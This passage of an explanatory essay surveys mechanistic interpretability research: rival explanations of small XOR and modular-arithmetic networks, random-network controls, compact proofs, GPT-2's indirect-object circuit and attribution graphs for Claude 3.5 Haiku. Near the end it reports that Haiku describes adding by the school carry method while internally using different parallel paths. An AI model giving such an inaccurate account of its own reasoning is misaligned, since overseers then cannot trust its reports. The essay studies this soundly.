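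In one of their two searches for explanations, Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label every neuron with a logical operation that fitted its activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might run. Interchange interventions gave a perfect score to 159 alignments, including some for each algorithm. There were fewer alignments than circuits, but the alignments are the more serious result for causal abstraction because they had passed every swap, while the circuits only had to give the right outputs and have consistent labels. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if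 they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, and most of the explanations they found are incompatible in this sense.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four operations.

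A wrong account can pass unusually easily on XOR because the task has only four possible inputs. Swapping one variable gives 16 combinations of base and source, compared with a million for a task that takes three numbers between 1 and 10. Tasks with more possible inputs give more chances to reject an account, but larger networks also have more places to look for one. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but want anyone who thinks so to show why.

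### Comparing with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

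The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, and demonstrates it with a version of BERT whose weights were all random. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the reviewer's opinion better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after a standard correction for multiple tests. The probe, by contrast, succeeded because even random lists of numbers can identify words, and random layers scramble this information without erasing it, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

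The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network. If B copies have been tested and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 0.048, and with 100 copies it is 0.0099.

This control changed the conclusions of ordinary probing experiments. Probes for opinion beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not score significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, a probe on a Pythia model's initial lists of numbers for place names, before any layer had run, predicted about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. The trained layers improved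 on this only slightly, though the difference from randomised layers was statistically clear by the end.

This means that we should give less credit to the training of those layers, not that the layers lack the information. The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising the layers while keeping the initial lists tests something different from randomising everything, and using a partly trained copy tests something else again.

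The same control helps test flexible translations. With the largest Pythia model, the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly both before and after training, so its score is not evidence of anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. Passing it shows that an account depends on something the network learned, but several incompatible accounts could all pass.

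### Choosing the simplest

One could also choose the simplest of the accounts that fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend simplicity as one of several virtues for judging explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

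*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either neuron alone changes no output, so three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour: A alone, B alone, and both together. A alone and B alone are the simplest, but we can't use any reasonable measure of simplicity to choose between them, because A and B play identical roles in the network.

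If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the account with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the account with only A, which leaves only the account with both neurons. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose between accounts that survive the same interventions, but choosing the shortest account before intervening would have discarded the remaining account here.

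The example is easy because anyone can see which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal it.

### Accounts that have to fit together

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make simplicity part of the definition of a good account and put strict limits on it. They separate a network's *syntax*, meaning its parts and how they connect, from its *semantics*, meaning what each part computes. In a *compositional interpretation*, the description of each part it covers must agree with how that part behaves, so readers can combine the descriptions to work out what the whole network does.

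Gauderis and colleagues add a stricter condition, that it must be possible to reconstruct what each part computes from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. This excludes descriptions such as "this part is a mathematical function", which would be true of any part. Among the accounts that meet the condition, they prefer the shortest. This resembles Dennett's test for patterns, which counts the length of a description together with its list of exceptions. But because researchers can know exactly what a network computes, Gauderis and colleagues limit the error first and then minimise the length.

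They also allow researchers to rearrange a network before describing it. In their illustration, a network identifies animals and their colours using parts that mix the two jobs. An equivalent network has a separate part for each job, and each part can be described briefly.

The proposal would rule out the trivial account of the adding network if the network's separate parts are specified, since "it outputs the total" does not say what each one computes. It depends on several assumptions, however:

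- *The decoding rule is fixed.* The definition asks only that some rule exist for turning descriptions back into computations. A rule that was free to vary could decode "squares the number" as whatever the part really does. The condition has force only if words keep their ordinary meanings.
- *Small errors stay small.* If ten parts in a row each double their input, an error of 0.01 in the first becomes an error of about 5 in the output.
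- *Short means readable.* Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the reader. To avoid asking people, they measure it on the network's own parts, and derive conditions under which a more compact network should also have a shorter explanation.
- *Rearranging preserves the steps that matter.* A rearrangement that kept only the outputs the same could turn a left-first adder into a right-first one, and a perfect account of the new network would then misdescribe the old one.

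Gauderis and colleagues note that checking the parts on ordinary inputs shows only that the account fits what normally happens. To show that it gets causes right, researchers have to check it on activations changed by interventions. Their proposal therefore adds requirements to intervention tests rather than replacing them.

### Accepting several accounts

Researchers could also stop looking for a single account. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If people want an account to predict or control a network, any account that lets them do so reliably may be good enough.

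This works best when the accounts serve different purposes or state the same facts in different words. It works less well when they contradict each other about the steps, as rival accounts of small networks trained on group multiplication have. Someone planning to modify a network needs to know whether it adds left-first or right-first, because the same change would have different effects in each case.

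*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to accept several accounts without accepting every account. Researchers first state which questions an account has to answer, which kinds of account they allow, and how they measure error. After that, it is a matter of fact which accounts do best. If several do equally well, the researchers should report all of them, or what those accounts have in common. The paper argues that even people who believe in one true account should accept this approach, since they too need evidence that singles it out.

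Trying more interventions can only shorten the list of accounts that predict every result correctly. A researcher who had tried only the source (4, 5, 6) on the base (1, 2, 3) would have to report both ways of adding three numbers. Also trying the source (4, 5, 7) would rule out at least one.

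## Small networks whose computation has been explained in full

Researchers have come closest to complete accounts with very small networks trained to do arithmetic. The best-known example does *modular addition*, the kind of addition used with clock times. A meeting that starts at 7 and lasts 8 hours ends at 3, because the count starts again after 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those answers but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

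### Adding angles

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding them gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. For 7 these are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

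- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

In the example, the cosine is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which together give the point at 90 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer C a score of cos(A + B − C), which it can calculate from the cosines and sines of A + B and C. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

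On a single clock with 113 hours, the two points next to the right answer score 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so a small error could change the result. The network avoids this by using several clocks that run at different speeds. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five, and adding 1 moved their hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps, each 1/113 of a turn. On the first clock, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight moves of 14 steps come to 112, one short of a full turn. If all five clocks count equally, that answer scores 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

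### How much of the network the account covers

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the clocks in the weights. The lists of numbers that represent the 113 hours could have combined 56 different speeds. Only six were more than negligibly present, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn the last neurons' outputs into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five clocks. The cosine and sine of the sum explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in activations along these directions (the same measure as "squared error removed").

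Removing any one of the five speeds from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula based on one clock's cosines and sines. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

The clock account, with one fitted strength for each speed, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, which is a lot for a few lines of text about a network with more than 200,000 weights. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore adds better than the network does, so the two are not the same. The test is also not very sensitive, because the network already gave the right answers a probability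 of about 0.9999998.

The account was based on the finished network, but it also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training if it had used only the five speeds. This began to improve well before accuracy on new pairs did. The clocks had formed gradually, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, when training's pressure towards smaller weights removed the memorised answers.

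The identities require multiplication, but ReLU neurons only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what these neurons produce without explaining how. Its explanation, for related networks, is that the neurons together perform numerical integration, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips.

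### The same sums by another method

A slightly different network can give the same answers without using the clock method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. One was a standard one-layer transformer, which used the clock method. In another, they fixed the attention step so that it always combined the two numbers in the same proportions. This network also placed the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly, but it could not use attention to multiply.

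Zhong and colleagues call its method the *pizza* algorithm, because it works with points inside the circle. The network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, all pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on one line through the centre:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 225° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 225° | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 225° | 0.26 |
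| 4 and 11 | 45° | 0.26 |
| 3 and 12 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 45° | 0.97 |

Doubling either direction gives 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the sums are different. The scores are also low when the numbers are nearly opposite. The clock method doesn't have this weakness, so the two accounts predict different scores but the same final answers.

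Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, with failures at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles, accuracy was 91 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

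An account that describes the wrong method can still explain 75 per cent of the variance, because the wrong method and the right one both give the highest score to the same answer. Someone who had tested only the clock account might have attributed the remaining 25 per cent to noise.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention step they left free. The clock method dominated when attention was mostly free and the pizza method when it was mostly fixed, and wider networks were more likely to use the pizza method. Some networks seemed to use both. Most did not fit either method neatly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. A full explanation of how one network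 adds therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other networks that add.

Later work found that clock and pizza networks have more in common when described more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of identifying a number from several partial clues. Each speed narrows down the possible answers, and together the speeds pick out one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that these networks also tend to arrange their output scores in the same shape. The shared account explains why both networks need several speeds, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing which method it uses.

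### Shuffling five cards

Addition on a clock is an example of a *group*, a set of actions that can be combined and undone. Turning a dial by 7 hours and then by 8 has the same effect as turning it by 3. Shuffles of a row of cards also form a group. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, if leaving them alone counts as a shuffle, and any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. Unlike turns of a dial, shuffles can give different results when done in a different order. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

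Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They proposed that the networks use a more general form of the clock method. Each shuffle can be written as a *matrix*, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices of the two shuffles, multiplies them and compares the product with every possible answer. For a clock, the matrices are two by two and contain the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found.

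The network they studied most closely used two kinds of matrix. One is a single number, 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. The other is four by four, and the score it gives an answer is the number of cards the answer puts in the right place, minus one. Scores based on these two kinds of matrix explained 85 per cent of the variance in the network's output. Removing the product of the four-by-four matrices from the neurons made the network do worse than guessing.

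Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except matrices that are just single numbers. They proposed that the neurons check simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in place 1 to place 5. The shuffles for which such a fact is true form a *coset*, one of the equal-sized pieces into which a group can be divided.

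A neuron can check by addition whether the card from place 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to some middle place, and the second shuffle moves a card from some middle place to place 5. The card from place 1 ends up in place 5 only if the two middle places are the same. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on its middle place, and the second contributes the opposite number for the same place. If both middle places are place 2, the contributions, 2 and −2, cancel. If they are places 2 and 4, the contributions are 2 and 2, and the neuron becomes active, which rules out the card ending up in place 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to detect the mismatches this neuron misses. Together, the 25 facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle.

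Stander and colleagues tested the account by intervening in 128 networks. When they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contributions, these no longer cancelled the other's, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs left accuracy at 100 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information in negative sums, lowered the loss. They say the matrix account does not predict this last result.

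It is hard to tell from the output which account is right, because both imply much the same scores. Counting the cosets that an answer shares with the right one is close to counting the cards it puts in the right place. The dispute is over how the network computes those scores. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult to interpret a network and be confident of the result, even in a setting this simple.

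### Scoring an account by the proof it allows

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If an account correctly describes how a network works, it should help someone prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. The researcher writes a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and proves that this minimum never exceeds the real accuracy. The researcher then judges the account by the length of the proof, measured by the number of operations the program performs, and by how close the minimum is to the real accuracy.

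They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The account of these networks is short. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies whatever gets the most attention. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison. These are some of the 102 kinds of proof they tried:

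| What the proof uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the simple attention rule | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The attention rule, with a cruder limit on leftover errors | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Dividing the network into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter, because it is then enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the account makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guarantee becomes much weaker because the rule is only approximately true of the network, and the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything the rule leaves out. Proofs of the same kind gave better guarantees for networks that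 followed the rule more closely, which suggests that the grade reflects faithfulness.

The largest obstacle is the build-up of small errors that follow no pattern. Part of the attention calculation multiplies four matrices, and a simple approximation of their product has a small error. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives a bound on the total error that is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing. The same thing happens in ordinary sums. If 10,000 numbers are each wrong by 0.01 in a random direction, their total is typically wrong by about 1, but it could be wrong by 100.

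A proof must include a reason why the errors do not compound if it is to rule out the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason exists. If they are right, a short account could be nearly correct yet have no short proof. They suggest replacing some guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but would not protect against rare inputs.

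### A revised account of the shuffles

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to examine the dispute over shuffling in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They concluded that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had both described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account gives the condition under which the two contributions cancel, but many different weights would meet that condition, and some of them would produce a network that adds up the evidence badly. It also leaves the output weights largely unspecified.

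In the revised account, the network has learned five points, one for each card, spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions. (With four cards, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions.) Every shuffle moves these points onto one another. Each neuron handles one pair of points, and a complete set of neurons covers all 25 pairs. The neurons' contributions add up to a score that depends only on how an answer differs from the right one, whichever two shuffles the network is combining.

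This account explains both earlier observations. The matrices describe how the points move, and a neuron takes only a few different values because many shuffles move a point to the same place. The account also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. According to Wu and colleagues, the common kind needs 25 neurons and the rare kind needs 100.

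To turn the account into a proof, their program first builds an ideal network that follows the account exactly. Because of the symmetry, running the ideal network once is enough to find the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds every other score. The program then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever that difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right. An error in the account only makes the calculated difference larger, so it cannot produce a false guarantee.

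Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five cards. Running each network on all 14,400 pairs took 2.2 seconds on average and showed that the networks were accurate. The proof based on the revised account took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The proof based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

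When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good guarantee, they found that many did depart from the revised account, for example by leaving out some pairs of points. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. The earlier observations about neurons hold for all 100, so the revised account explains more but applies to fewer networks.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those interventions was therefore weak evidence for the account. A good guarantee is much stronger evidence, but a bad one doesn't show that an account is false, since someone may have translated the account into a proof clumsily. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because they reflect many of the qualities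 of a good explanation. Jaburi also worked on the revised account, so this opinion is not independent.

A compact proof measures an account only by what the account implies about accuracy, so two different accounts of the steps could in principle allow equally good proofs. A proof with two million operations is short for a computer, but nobody would read it; the readable part is the account that made the proof possible.

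### Beyond toy arithmetic

Accounts this complete have so far depended on unusually favourable conditions. Each network does one task that follows a short rule, so the limits on short descriptions of complex functions hardly apply. Researchers can check every input, and they knew the mathematics they needed before they started. Stander and colleagues list similar advantages but still found the work hard, and Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort.

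Multiplication on a clock shows most clearly why an explanation needs the right mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks turn this multiplication into addition by using exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with seven hours, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, and so does 2 × 6 = 12. Described in terms of exponents, the network uses only a few speeds, as it does for addition. Researchers had earlier looked for these speeds without converting to exponents, and the networks seemed to use all of them, which suggested a messier method. A network that looks impossible to summarise may therefore only need a description in different terms.

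Other recent work applies the same methods to new kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. The input is more realistic, but the task is still modular addition. No comparable explanation exists for an ordinary language model. Researchers have traced part of how Claude adds two-digit numbers. But Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and our understanding of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

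Another practical problem with compact proofs is that people have so far written them by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper uses *crosscoders*, tools that learn a list of features shared by several layers of a network, so that a proof would not need a separate list for each layer. Crosscoders trained with an added penalty kept a significant share of the model's performance even when each neuron could use only its strongest feature on any given input. This restriction would make accounts much simpler, but the performance is still well short of the near-perfect scores that the clock formula reached.

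## What accounts of large language models leave out

Accounts of language models usually cover one behaviour, or even a single prompt. Such an account can leave out the rest of the model without being false, but gaps in its explanation of that behaviour or prompt are more serious.

### Who got the drink

One of the most studied accounts concerns how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. If a text says that Mary and John went to a shop together and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched the model for the circuit responsible.

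Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers contains 12 *attention heads*, which work side by side and bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang's team found 26 heads that together carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Three groups of heads do most of this:

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first.
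- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) reduce the weight that later heads give to "John".
- *Name mover heads* copy the name with the most weight, now "Mary", to the output.

Two more groups detect the repeated name in a different way. Another group lowers the correct name's score, perhaps to limit the damage when the model is wrong. The last group consists of backups.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average activation over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed information about which name is repeated but not that a name should come next. The average gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and a gap of 3.10 makes it about 22 times as likely.

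The account leaves out more than the missing 13 per cent suggests. The test left the small networks between the attention steps running, and the account does not explain what they contribute, although GPT-2 cannot do the task when all of them after the first layer are disabled. Disabling all the name mover heads unexpectedly reduced the gap by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to do the same job. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

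Some attention heads in GPT-2 small act as backups, taking over when other heads are removed. "Interpretability in the Wild" therefore tests its 26-head circuit for *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when heads were removed at random or one group at a time. But a deliberate search found removals that made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original gap between its scores for the right and wrong names. A simpler circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of that original gap, closer than the 26 heads did, although its incompleteness was easier to show. A high faithfulness score thus does not show that an account has found all the parts that matter.

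### How the test changes the score

The figure of 87 per cent also depends on details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small, reasonable changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). When they replaced the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This version arguably suits the account better, since the account specifies connections. Replacing activations at every word, rather than only at the words the account specifies, lowered the score.

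Even the order of the arithmetic affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's gap between the names is 1 for one sentence and 5 for another, and the circuit's gaps are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200 and 80, which average 140.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

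The choice of what replaces the omitted parts can change what a circuit has to explain. Replacing an attention head's activation with zero, unlike replacing it with an average, also removes the information that a name should come next. The circuit then has to include whatever parts determine that the next word is a name. Anyone who reports a faithfulness score therefore has to specify what replaced the omitted parts, as well as the inputs and the measure.

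### From heads to features

An attention head can do unrelated jobs in different texts, so later accounts mostly use features. Researchers often find these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to copy a model's activations through a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Each position in the list is a feature with its own direction. Training adjusts the directions until a few features are enough to approximate each activation.

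An ideal sparse autoencoder for the colour network would have one feature each for red, green and blue, and would describe single colours correctly. But dark red and salmon pink produce the same activation, and because the autoencoder is trained to keep few features active, it would describe both as dark red.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards an accurate copy, whether or not anyone can read the features. A person or another model later labels each feature by looking at texts that activate it and naming what they have in common. A label can fit those texts but not others. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

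### Tracing one prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that connects features into an account of a single prompt, called an *attribution graph*. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The method has seven steps:

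1. *Train a replacement.* A *cross-layer transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features learn to reproduce the output of the small networks that process each token separately. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
2. *Substitute it for one prompt.* The features take the place of those small networks. The attention steps keep the patterns they had when the original model ran on the prompt.
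3. *Add error terms.* At every layer and token, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce.
4. *Trace the influences.* They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up, but even a short prompt can have millions of them.
5. *Prune.* They keep the features and connections that affect the answer most. This typically removes nine tenths of the graph's nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains.
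6. *Label and group.* They name the remaining features and combine similar ones by hand, for example into a "Texas" group.
7. *Intervene.* They change those features in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, the original model answered "Sacramento".

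Because the error terms make the graph's output match the model's exactly, the match is not evidence for the account. A better test is to run the replacement model without them. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement using the largest transcoder predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. They do not report this figure for Haiku, but its transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

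Pruning then exchanges completeness for readability. The researchers' *completeness score* measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Here are four versions of one graph, for a prompt about an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are even simpler, often leaving out necessary but dull features, such as those that recognise a maths problem. The researchers did not measure how much behaviour these diagrams explain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Other groups, including researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have since replicated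 and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### Where the graphs fail

The method copies attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The method's graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model retrieved that word. When the model is asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

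In another case, a prompt asked, in scrambled capital letters, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default, although an answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Claude can answer questions about familiar names because those names suppress its features for declining to answer.

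Features can also be too narrow to match the concepts people use. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specific features, so an account that reproduces more of the model may also need more labels.

The interventions support the broad outline of the graphs more than the details. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement with its error terms. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over more layers. Šekrst and Geld add that an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement. They think that observing the original model's answer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the changed features still belong to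 the transcoder. The swap from Texas to California is therefore good evidence that something in Haiku acts like a choice of state, but weaker evidence that Haiku divides its computation the way the graph does.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A model's own account of how it adds can differ greatly from what happens inside it. Haiku describes adding 36 and 59 by the method taught at school, which is to add the last digits, carry the one and then add the tens. Internally, it uses several paths at once. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

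When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the one. The graph for that conversation contained the same approximate and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The school method always gives the right sum, so the model's explanation is behaviourally faithful whenever the model adds correctly, but it misdescribes the steps the model used.

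Most tests supported the graph's account. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the rough size. However, suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same reasoning adding 6 to 6 would give 92. The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for two final 9s changed the prediction to 1998.

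Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition because researchers can plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from example texts alone. For example, they took the feature for 6 plus 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", although it does not respond to 2 plus 3. They expect labels for vaguer concepts, such as different shades of refusal, to be worse.

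These paths may also have more than one good description. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, consistent with the clock method from modular addition. Ameisen's team see their rough and exact paths as versions of the same method, but some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description based on circles.

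### Familiar inputs and new ones

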